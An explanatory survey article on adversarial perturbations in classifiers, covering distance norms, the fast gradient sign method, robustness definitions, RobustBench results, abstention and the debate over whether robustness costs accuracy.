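# Distinguishing Adversarial Perturbations from Legitimate Feature-Driven Changes in Classifier Decisions

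## What it means for a small change to alter a classifier's decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include a program that sorts photographs into "panda" and "wombat" and a rule that a bank uses to approve or refuse loans. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel or an applicant's income, debts and age. Many classifiers compute a score from this list and use it to pick the class, for instance "panda" if the score is above zero and "wombat" otherwise. The inputs at which the decision switches from one class to another form the classifier's decision boundary.

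Any classifier that uses at least two of its classes has a decision boundary. Where inputs can vary continuously, two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so some small changes will alter the decision however good the classifier is. Often the decision should change, as when one brushstroke turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, or a birthday makes a person eligible to vote. In other cases the new decision is plainly wrong, as when pixel changes that nobody can see turn the answer "panda" into "wombat". An adversarial perturbation is a small change, usually found by optimisation, that makes a classifier wrong although the true class of the input has not changed. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

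### Distance between inputs

A perturbation is the difference between an original input and its changed version, whatever caused it. Calling one "small" requires a measure of distance, and most of the literature uses a family of measures called the Lp norms. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), a survey of the field, lists the three in common use. L0 counts the coordinates that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one coordinate.

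Changing an input of three numbers from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.9, 0.5) alters two of them, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. Changing the original input to (0.5, 0.5, 0.95) instead gives an L0 distance of 1 and L2 and L-infinity distances of 0.45. The second change is therefore smaller than the first under L0 and L2 but larger under L-infinity.

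An input's perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance, called the radius, of that input. The name fits L2 best, because under L-infinity each coordinate can move by the full radius regardless of the others, which makes the ball a cube when there are three coordinates. A ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) contains (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) under L-infinity but not under L2, where that point lies about 0.17 away.

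Choosing a norm and a radius defines a threat model, which specifies the perturbations a classifier has to withstand. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, defends norm balls as making the adversary's power explicit and reproducible, but grants that no norm perfectly models human perception. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can change nearly every pixel value and leave the picture looking the same.

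### How researchers found adversarial examples

People fooled classifiers on purpose well before the present wave of deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace the published work back to 2004, when researchers got e-mails past linear spam filters by altering the text. Such attacks could rewrite every character. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a very small change can fool a deep neural network, a classifier that passes its input through many layers of simple functions. They started from an image that the network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye. The same altered image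 often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes can alter a deep network's decision because the network behaves too much like a linear classifier, and an input with enough dimensions is easy to push across a linear classifier's boundary. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

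### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight is either +1 or −1. Raise each input whose weight is +1 by 0.01, and lower each input whose weight is −1 by 0.01. Every one of these shifts adds 0.01 to the score, so together they add

1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10.

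An input that had a score of −6 now has a score of 4, so the decision flips. The largest change to any coordinate is 0.01, which is the perturbation's L-infinity size. In Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula, shifting each of *n* inputs by ε moves the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The change in the score grows with the number of inputs, which may be hundreds of thousands for a photograph, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε.

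The shifts change the score by 10 because their directions are coordinated. If a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, the contributions would mostly cancel. The expected change in the score would be zero and its typical size about 0.3, some thirty times less than 10. Experimental results are consistent with this. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise), whereas a larger network of the same type, trained on adversarial examples, misclassified only 17.9%.

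To attack a network that is not linear, they treated it as if it were linear close to the given input. Their fast gradient sign method computes, for every pixel, whether raising it would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

perturbation = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where *J* is the cost that training tries to reduce and ∇ₓJ its slope with respect to the input. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, this changed the classification of an ImageNet photograph by GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time. For a truly linear classifier the method is exact. One that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after a shift of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size is visible, but people still read the digits without difficulty. That so crude a method works on deep networks is good evidence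 that near-linearity is part of the cause, though it does not exclude other causes, and whether the perturbations are noise or carry real features of another class is a further dispute.

The arithmetic also does not determine whether the flipped decision is wrong. Suppose the true class depends on the sign of another weighted sum of the same 1,000 inputs, with weights of +1 and −1, and that this true score also starts at −6. If all its weights match the classifier's, the true score rises to 4 as well and the new decision is correct. If half match and half have the opposite sign, the changes to the true score cancel, so it stays at −6 and the new decision is wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a general version for a linear classifier and a linear true rule. A correctly classified input has an adversarial example whenever it lies nearer to the classifier's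 boundary than to the true one. If the two sets of weights point in sufficiently different directions, an adversarial example exists even when the input lies further from the classifier's boundary than from the true one.

### Four cases

A classifier can be right or wrong whether it changes its decision or keeps it. There are four cases, depending on whether the true class changes and whether the decision changes.

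| True class | Decision | Case | Image example | Example about a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Justified stability | Invisible pixel changes alter a photograph of a panda, and the output stays "panda". | A loan applicant corrects the spelling of her street, and the bank's classifier still approves the loan. |
| Changed | Changed | Justified change | A brushstroke turns a 3 into an 8, and the output moves from "3" to "8". | A citizen reaches the voting age, and the output moves from "not eligible" to "eligible". |
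| Unchanged | Changed | Oversensitivity | Invisible pixel changes alter a photograph of a panda, and the output becomes "wombat". | The applicant corrects the spelling of her street, and the classifier now refuses the loan. |
| Changed | Unchanged | Excessive invariance | A brushstroke turns a 3 into an 8, and the output stays "3". | The citizen reaches the voting age, and the output stays "not eligible". |

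The same spelling correction and the same brushstroke each appear twice because the perturbation and its size are not enough to determine whether a change in the classifier's decision is adversarial or driven by a legitimate feature.

The pairing of the two faults comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They judge a classifier against an "oracle", which may be a human, and call a perturbation "semantic" if it changes the oracle's class and "nuisance" if it does not. Earlier research had concentrated on networks that react to nuisance changes. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that networks also ignore semantic ones. They constructed images with quite different contents that received identical probabilities from an ImageNet network for all 1,000 classes. In a simpler test, a network learned to distinguish points on a small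 sphere from points on a sphere ten times as large with 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from one sphere to the other without changing its prediction. Since they did not restrict themselves to small changes, these results establish that the fault exists but provide little evidence of how often a slight change exposes it.

The table applies only to inputs that the classifier originally got right. If the original decision was wrong, changing it while the true class stays the same may correct the mistake. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, treat a mistake on the original input as ordinary classification error and reserve the word "adversarial" for perturbations that make a correct decision wrong. With more than two classes, the true class and the decision can both change without the new decision being justified. For example, when a 3 becomes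 an 8 and the output moves from "3" to "5", the new decision does not match the new class.

### The true class and the Bayes classifier

Everything in the table depends on the true class, the class an input belongs to by the standard the task has to follow. For a photograph, that standard is usually human judgement. For a tumour it may be a measured fact, such as a biopsy result, and for the right to vote it is a legal rule. Work on images mostly relies on human judgement. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defences against adversarial examples, equates the "ground-truth classifier" with the prevailing human judgement, and Suggala and colleagues give the human visual system as their example of a reference. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* adds a category for inputs that belong to no class. For example, a picture of pure static shows neither a panda nor a wombat, so no decision about it can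 be right.

An input's true class can differ from the output of the Bayes classifier, the classifier with the lowest possible error on a given data distribution (how often each input occurs together with each class). *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains that the Bayes classifier predicts the most probable class at each point. Suppose that 70 of every 100 applicants with identical files repay their loans. The Bayes classifier predicts "will repay" for all 100 and is wrong about the 30 who do not. No classifier using only these files can do better.

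A Bayes classifier's decision can also differ from the true class on inputs that never occur in the data. A camera would not produce a photograph with artificial noise added, so the data distribution gives such an image no probability, and a classifier can assign it any class and still have the lowest possible error. A person looking at the image still sees a panda. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives an exact construction of this effect, which can be illustrated with inputs made of two numbers. In the data, the first number lies between −1 and 1, the second is always 0, and the true class is the sign of the first. A classifier that adds nine times the second number to the first and decides by the sign of the result makes no errors on such data, so it is a Bayes classifier. Moving the input from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.06) lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.04 and flips the decision, although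 the first number, which alone determines the true class, is still 0.5. The same can happen at every point in the data with a shift of at most slightly more than 0.11, so a classifier can be perfectly accurate on natural inputs and still be oversensitive to small changes to them.

### The question and four answers

Placing a given change of decision in the table requires both a standard and evidence. The standard is open to dispute because a human judgement, a legal rule and a data distribution can support different labels for the same input. The evidence is often missing because nobody has labelled the changed version, even if someone has labelled the original.

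Researchers hold four competing views on when a small change to an input should alter a classifier's decision. The first is that no sufficiently small change should, which formal definitions of robustness express by requiring a single output across a whole perturbation ball. Suggala and colleagues hold that only a change in the true class justifies a change of decision. Chowdhury and Urner argue in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) and *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) that the data should determine how much change a classifier tolerates, so that the radius varies with the local distance between the classes. For decisions about people, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argue in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that individuals who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar decisions. Only relevant differences then justify different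 decisions, perhaps including a few days of age on either side of a legal threshold.

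## The view that no sufficiently small change should alter a decision

Most formal work on robustness starts from some version of the rule that a classifier's output must stay the same throughout a perturbation ball of fixed radius. The rule is attractive mainly because nobody has to label the changed inputs. A tester needs only the classifier, an original input and at most one label. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that even a small MNIST image can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, so labelling them all is impossible.

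The rule also applies regardless of what an attacker wants. A spammer needs one particular wrong answer, a vandal may be content with any wrong answer, and a dirty camera lens has no aim. If the output is constant across the ball, none of them can change it without exceeding the radius. For images, common sense also supports the rule. If the radius is so small that people see no difference, an altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, and a classifier has no good reason to change its answer. Experiments with human observers can check whether people see a difference.

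### Local robustness, global robustness and the robust loss

Write *h* for the classifier, ε for the radius and ‖x − v‖ for the distance between two inputs under the chosen norm. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two standard requirements. A classifier is locally robust at an input *v* if

for every input x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε implies h(x) = h(v).

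It is globally robust if the same holds around every input:

for all inputs v and x: ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε implies h(x) = h(v).

Neither formula mentions the true class, so a classifier that answers "panda" to everything satisfies both. The robust loss, which Chowdhury and Urner describe as the most common way to score robustness, brings in the true class *y* of the original input *x*:

ℓ(h, x, y) = 1 if some z within distance ε of x has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

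The loss is 1 if the classifier misclassifies *x* or if its decision boundary passes within ε of *x*. The average loss over the data distribution is the expected robust loss, and one minus this is the robust accuracy.

These formulas rest on two definitions of an adversarial example, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) compare in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Under "prediction change", an altered input x′ is adversarial if h(x′) differs from h(x), the original decision. Under "corrupted instance", it is adversarial if h(x′) differs from the true class of the original input. Local robustness excludes prediction changes, whereas the robust loss counts corrupted instances. The definitions agree whenever the original decision was correct but can differ when it was wrong, as the second and third rows of this table show for a handwritten 3.

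| True class, before and after | Decision, before and after | Adversarial under prediction change? | Adversarial under corrupted instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | "3", then "8" | Yes | Yes |
| 3, then 3 | "8", then "8" | No | Yes |
| 3, then 3 | "8", then "3" | Yes | No |
| 3, then 8 | "3", then "8" | Yes | Yes |
| 3, then 8 | "3", then "3" | No | No |

In the second row, the network is stable but wrong. Wang and colleagues object to the prediction-change definition because a network that always returns the same incorrect answer would get a perfect score. In the last two rows, a brushstroke has turned the 3 into an 8, and under both definitions the correct new answer is a fault and the outdated one is a success. The "error region" definition, which compares the new decision with the new true class, gets these rows right, but testers can seldom apply it because changed inputs usually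 have no labels. The fixed-radius view therefore requires a ball small enough that no change inside it alters the true class.

### Attacks, certificates and RobustBench

A classifier is locally robust at a given input if every input in a small ball around it receives the same output, so a single counterexample refutes local robustness. An attack searches the ball for one. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed, so the share of inputs that withstand the attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no input in the ball receives a different output, and it usually relies on a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. Some robust inputs fail the condition, so the certified share is a lower bound.

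Mu and Lim report that the gap between the two bounds often remains large. They warn that using an attack to rank classifiers can put them in the wrong order, particularly when developers trained some of them against similar attacks.

A common test reduces this problem. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Some use the network's internals ("white-box") and others only its outputs ("black-box"). The organisers restrict which models may enter and invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence. They concentrate on robustness against actual attacks, but also accept models with proofs of robustness.

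Each entry has a clean accuracy, measured on unaltered test images, and a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of all 186 robust models on the leaderboard. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The best models on each track were as follows:

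| Images | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four models use MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in 2024, and the board listed nothing newer when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026. The model in the first row misclassifies 6.4% of the unaltered images and classifies another 18.3% correctly until an attack changes its answer. So even the best defence leaves nearly one image in five open to attack at this radius, and the true share may be higher because the attacks used to measure it can miss vulnerable images. The robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary models.

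The two CIFAR-10 rows measure robustness under different threat models. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the radius in the second row. A score of 87% under one threat model therefore does not mean that a classifier is more robust than one that scores 75% under the other. Scores within a single row can be compared directly. This is an achievement of the fixed-radius approach, because developers who disagree about what counts as a justified change can still agree on which model withstood more attacks.

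### When two classes lie closer together than the radius

Chowdhury and Urner test the robust loss on an example with only two possible inputs, which are equally common. One always belongs to class 0 and the other always to class 1, and they are closer together than the radius. For example, the inputs could be 0.50 and 0.52, with a radius of 0.03.

A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.51 never makes a mistake. But the ball around 0.50 contains 0.52, where the output is 1, and the ball around 0.52 contains 0.50, where the output is 0. Its robust loss is 1 at both points, so the average is 1, the worst possible value. Now take a classifier that always answers 0. At 0.50 its robust loss is 0, because every input in the ball receives the correct answer. At 0.52 it is simply wrong and the loss is 1. The average is

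½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

No classifier can do better. To have a loss of 0 at 0.50, a classifier must output 0 throughout the ball, including at 0.52, where the correct output is 1. So the classifier that errs half the time scores better than the one that never errs. If the criterion is local robustness and ignores the true class, the constant classifier even gets a perfect score.

Chowdhury and Urner acknowledge that they deliberately mismatched the radius and the distribution. A classifier can have a robust loss of 0 only if inputs of opposite classes lie at least twice the radius apart. With a radius of 0.01, the inputs in their example meet that condition, and the errorless classifier's robust loss falls to 0. The example is therefore not evidence that the radii on RobustBench are too large for photographs.

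A defender can correctly reply that 0.03 was never "sufficiently small" for these data. But choosing a small enough radius requires knowing how close to an input the true class changes, and the fixed-radius rule was attractive partly because it was supposed to make that information unnecessary. A radius that suits one part of the data may also be too large for another, which is why Chowdhury and Urner let it vary.

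### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a classifier on real-valued inputs cannot be globally robust for any positive radius, however small, unless it gives every input the same class.

Suppose the classifier assigns class *a* to one input and class *b* to another. The straight line between them must cross the decision boundary at some point *z*. Every ball around *z*, however small, contains inputs with different outputs, so the classifier is not locally robust at *z* and therefore not globally robust.

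The same conclusion also follows step by step. If a globally robust classifier with a radius of 0.001 outputs 0 for the input 0.400, it must also output 0 for 0.401, hence for 0.402, and after 300 steps for 0.700. A rule that no small change may alter the output therefore rules out large changes altering it too, since a large change is a series of small ones. This version of the argument also covers discrete inputs, such as 8-bit pixels, as long as the radius is at least one step.

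Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the result with a classifier that has a single feature. They trained it with standard software on five points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 to class 1. The learned rule outputs 1 when

0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0,

which puts the boundary at about 0.6946. The classifier gets all five points right. The point 0.7, however, lies only about 0.0054 from the boundary, so it passes the test for local robustness only at radii below that. With a radius of 0.005 all five training points pass, and with a radius of 0.01 four of them do. At 0.6946 itself the classifier fails for every radius.

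In 2023 Izza and Marques-Silva called efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile", but in their 2025 version they wrote that such efforts "can be ineffective". The milder wording fits the proof better, because testing robustness on a sample of inputs can still establish true claims about those inputs. For example, a certificate for the point 0.7 with a radius of 0.005 remains true despite the failure at 0.6946, which is outside that radius.

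Sample tests can also distinguish better classifiers from worse ones, which the theorem cannot do. If the boundary lay at 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, all five training points would pass at any radius below 0.15. The theorem applies equally to this classifier and the original, but most people would prefer the one with the wider margin. The theorem does show that robustness at every tested input does not imply robustness at every input.

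Izza and Marques-Silva also looked for failures in five neural networks from the verification literature, four of them image classifiers trained on digits, small photographs or traffic signs. They joined two copies of each network and had a solver search for two nearby inputs with different outputs. For three networks, it found a pair at a radius of 0.001, taking between about 0.1 and 51 seconds. For the other two, it timed out after an hour at a radius of 0.1. Since the theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, the experiment mainly shows that a solver can sometimes find them quickly. The solver could choose both inputs, so the pairs need not resemble real images of digits or road signs.

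### Requiring robustness only at likely inputs

The most natural repair is to require robustness only around likely inputs. Benchmarks in effect do this already when they average over test images. The decision boundary can then run through regions without data, and the point 0.6946 is no longer an objection if nobody submits it.

Izza and Marques-Silva answer that developers have to infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs and may get it wrong. The distribution may also change after training, and unlikely inputs can still occur. These problems matter less for a photo-sorting program than for a system where one rare failure would be a disaster.

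Excluding some inputs altogether gives a firmer guarantee. If the one-feature classifier will never receive a value strictly between 0.4 and 0.7, it is globally robust over the remaining inputs for every radius below 0.3, because any two with different outputs are at least 0.3 apart. But this requires knowing that no input will fall in the gap. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest that constraints could exclude impossible combinations of features, such as an elderly person with a young age, but nobody has a complete list of what cannot occur in photographs. They also criticize definitions that require checking only a finite set of inputs, arguing that if the inputs were known in advance, there would be no need for machine learning.

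Wang and colleagues apply the idea to perturbations as well as inputs, averaging over random changes instead of taking the worst case in the ball. In their example, a network diagnoses disease from medical scans. One version might be fully robust on 80% of scans but often fail under random noise on the rest, while another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall. If the noise comes from imperfect equipment, they prefer the second version, even if it is fully robust on far fewer scans.

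A high average robustness score does not protect against deliberate attack. Random shifts mostly cancel while coordinated ones add up, so a classifier can have an almost perfect average and still fail whenever somebody searches for the right direction. Wang and colleagues accept this and offer their measure as a complement to worst-case robustness.

### Letting the classifier abstain

As another repair, *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) adds an "abstain" output to the classifier and measures two kinds of error. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier is wrong or abstains. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which the classifier assigns a wrong class to some point in the ball. Abstentions within the ball do not count toward adversarial error.

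Their simplest method starts from an ordinary classifier and abstains on every input within a distance γ of its boundary. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose margin is below t, where the margin is the distance to the boundary and has a minus sign if the classifier is wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that

natural error = F(γ), and adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ).

Raising γ can only raise the natural error and lower the bound on the adversarial error. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.01, the classifier without abstention has a natural error of 0 and an adversarial error of one in five, because an attacker can push 0.7 across the boundary. With γ = 0.01, the classifier abstains between about 0.6846 and 0.7046. No attack within the radius then produces a wrong class, but the classifier abstains at 0.7 even without an attack, so its natural error is one in five. Laidlaw and Feizi note that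 a classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%.

Computing the distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary is generally infeasible. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore attack each incoming input and abstain if the attack succeeds, but this is slow. They obtained lower errors of both kinds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training a network to classify and abstain at once.

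Abstention also creates new boundaries. At 0.7046 a tiny change still turns an answer into no answer, and the impossibility proof holds for three outputs as well as two. Abstaining therefore helps only where it is harmless. Laidlaw and Feizi argue that it often is, or at least that it is much better than a wrong answer, because a diagnostic program can ask for more tests and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop. But an attacker may want the car to stop, so the guarantee depends on the attacker's aim, unlike the original rule.

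### Counting only confident decisions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the requirement global but exempt decisions about which the network is unsure. Many networks turn their scores into one probability per class, and the highest of these is the network's confidence, conf(x). With a threshold κ, the requirement becomes

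for all inputs x and x′: if x′ is within the tolerance of x and conf(x) > κ, then h(x) = h(x′).

The tolerance sets a maximum difference for each feature. Two inputs within the tolerance may receive different classes as long as the network is confident about neither. Athavale and colleagues argue that different classes must be allowed near a boundary, since otherwise only networks that give every input the same label would pass. A network satisfies the formula if its confidence is κ or below wherever a boundary lies within the tolerance.

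They checked this for small networks with a solver that examines two copies of the network at once. One network was trained on data from 1,000 bank customers to separate good credit risks from bad. At confidence thresholds below 0.7, the solver found decisions that a small change reversed. Above about 0.75, it proved that there were none, even for the larger tolerances. Unlike a test-set score, this proof covers every possible input above the threshold, including untested ones, but it does not cover customers below the threshold.

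For three other networks, Athavale and colleagues report proofs for confidence values above 0.5. One of these networks predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With two classes, the higher probability exceeds 0.5 everywhere except on the decision boundary, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. By the step-by-step argument, a network can pass at that threshold only if its numerical features never change the decision. Such a proof may reflect how little the network uses those features more than its robustness to small changes in them.

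A network can also pass because it is never confident. Dividing all its final scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but pushes the confidence towards its minimum, and the formula places no requirement on decisions below the confidence threshold. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, guard against this in fairness checks built on the same formula. They search for the smallest threshold at which the network passes and then confirm that at least one input reaches it. This rules out guarantees that apply to no input, but a guarantee that applies to very few could still pass.

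The two points at 0.50 and 0.52 remain a problem for all these repairs. No input is more likely than these two, so restricting the requirement to likely inputs changes nothing. A classifier that may abstain can reach an adversarial error of 0 only by abstaining on both, although the right answer to each is certain. Even the errorless classifier satisfies the confidence formula only if its confidence at both points is no higher than the threshold. The ball around each point contains an input that truly belongs to the other class, and a rule based only on distance and the classifier's output cannot take that into account.

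## The view that only a change in the true class justifies a change of decision

A rule can take the true class into account by comparing the classifier's new decision with the class of the changed input. This allows the decision to change only where the true class does. It also reverses the two classifiers' scores on the points at 0.50 and 0.52. The classifier that never errs has a loss of 0, while the one that always answers 0 fails at both points, because both balls contain 0.52, where it is wrong.

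### Definitions that use a reference

Write *c* for the function that gives every input its true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, define the error-region risk of a classifier *h* at radius *r* as the probability that a random input *x* has a misclassified neighbour:

risk = Pr[some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)].

The error region is the set of inputs on which *h* and *c* disagree, and an attacker succeeds by moving an input into it. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls the same requirement "exact-in-the-ball" robustness. At radius 0, the risk is the ordinary error rate. A classifier identical to *c* has a risk of 0 at every radius because its error region is empty.

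This definition can also expose faults that a stability test misses. Suppose that inputs are strings of random bits and the true answer is "yes" when four particular bits are all 1. A classifier has learned too strict a rule and answers "yes" only if those four bits and 36 others are all 1. On average 20 of these 40 bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about 20 bits to change the classifier's decision, which makes it look very stable. But flipping two bits is enough, on average, to make the true answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no", so the classifier is excessively invariant. Diochnos and colleagues prove general bounds for rules of this kind and find that the older definitions overstate robustness when the learned rule is long and the true one is short.

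Suggala and colleagues use a narrower definition. They compare the classifier *f* with a reference classifier *g*, and call a perturbation δ of size at most ε adversarial if three conditions hold:

- f(x) = g(x): the classifier was right about the original input.
- g(x + δ) = g(x): the reference keeps its class.
- f(x + δ) ≠ g(x): the classifier's new decision differs from that class.

The second condition excludes changes such as a brushstroke that turns a 3 into an 8. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which a perturbation that meets the conditions exists. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) had already required an "oracle" to give the original and perturbed inputs the same class, and proposed measuring distance by the features that the oracle uses.

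*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) also sets three conditions for an adversarial perturbation. The changed input must lie in the task's domain, it must have the same true class as the original, and the classifier must get it wrong. Under the domain condition, changing a handwritten digit into a picture of static is not an adversarial perturbation, whatever class a digit classifier then assigns. Unlike Suggala and colleagues' definition, this one does not require the original decision to be correct, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has an adversarial perturbation of size zero.

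For a handwritten 3, the definitions give these verdicts:

| True class, before and after | Decision, before and after | Error region | Suggala and colleagues | Muthukumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 3 | "3", then "8" | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| 3, then 3 | "8", then "8" | Fault | No fault | Fault |
| 3, then 3 | "8", then "3" | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| 3, then 8 | "3", then "8" | No fault | No fault | No fault |
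| 3, then 8 | "3", then "3" | Fault | No fault | No fault |

All three definitions allow the correct new answer in the fourth row, which the fixed-radius rule counts as a fault. Only the error-region definition counts the outdated answer in the last row as a fault. Under the other two, excessive invariance is detected only as ordinary error, and only if the test data contain such inputs.

Some researchers prefer to define robustness without reference to the true class. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) adopts the principle that robustness and accuracy are separate but not necessarily conflicting objectives, and that a measure of robustness should not depend on accuracy. One practical reason to separate them is that a single error-region score does not show whether a classifier is fragile or merely inaccurate. However, a robustness measure that is independent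 of accuracy again gives constant classifiers a perfect score.

### The claim that robustness costs accuracy

The choice of definition matters most in a dispute over whether a classifier can be both robust and accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task and proves that no classifier can be both on it, if robustness means keeping the original label throughout the ball.

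Each input in their task belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the class with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the class. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time.

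An attacker who may shift every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that average from about +0.03 to about −0.03, which makes the classifier that uses it wrong on more than 99% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No classifier can have both advantages. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1. In unaltered data, these come from the 5% of class −1 inputs with a misleading strong feature. But an attacker can give 95% of class +1 inputs the same distribution. A classifier that labels the natural inputs correctly will mislabel the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy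 cannot exceed 19%. More training data would not help, since the bound holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

They also found that, on real images, training on adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full training sets. The trade-off still appears in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which compared twelve training methods on CIFAR-10 using the same small network design. The method with the highest clean accuracy, 85.50%, had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 37.20%. The paper's own method had the highest accuracy under attack, 51.65%, with a clean accuracy of 82.76%. Not every difference between methods is a trade-off, since one older method was less accurate than the paper's own on both measures, with 78.70% clean accuracy and 37.70% under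 attack.

### The reply that the definition creates the conflict

Suggala and colleagues answer that the conflict is only apparent and results from the definition. If a perturbation changes the true class, a classifier should not be penalized for changing its decision to match.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise. Suppose that the reference *g* is a Bayes classifier and that training may choose any classifier at all. Then every classifier that minimises

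ordinary risk + λ × adversarial risk

is a Bayes classifier, for any weight λ ≥ 0. The reason is simple. The reference itself has the lowest possible ordinary risk, and its adversarial risk is 0 because it cannot disagree with itself. It minimises both terms at once, so nothing has to be traded.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, apply a similar definition to the task of Tsipras and colleagues. They take the true class to be the more probable one given the input, and conclude that the attack changes it. With the numbers above, the strong feature multiplies the odds of its class by 19, which adds about 2.9 to the log-odds. The weak features together typically add about 18. The log-odds for an ordinary class +1 input are therefore about 21 in favour of +1 before the attack and about 15 in favour of −1 after it. Under the data distribution,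 the chance that the altered input belongs to class +1 is less than one in a million, so a classifier is correct to switch to −1.

Stutz and colleagues also have experimental evidence that training a classifier to keep the old label after the true class has changed harms accuracy. They altered images of letters with generative models, which are programs that produce new images resembling their training data. When they used a separate model for each class, the altered images kept their class, and training on them improved accuracy on unaltered images. A single model for all classes changed the class of some images, and training on the altered images with their old labels slightly reduced accuracy.

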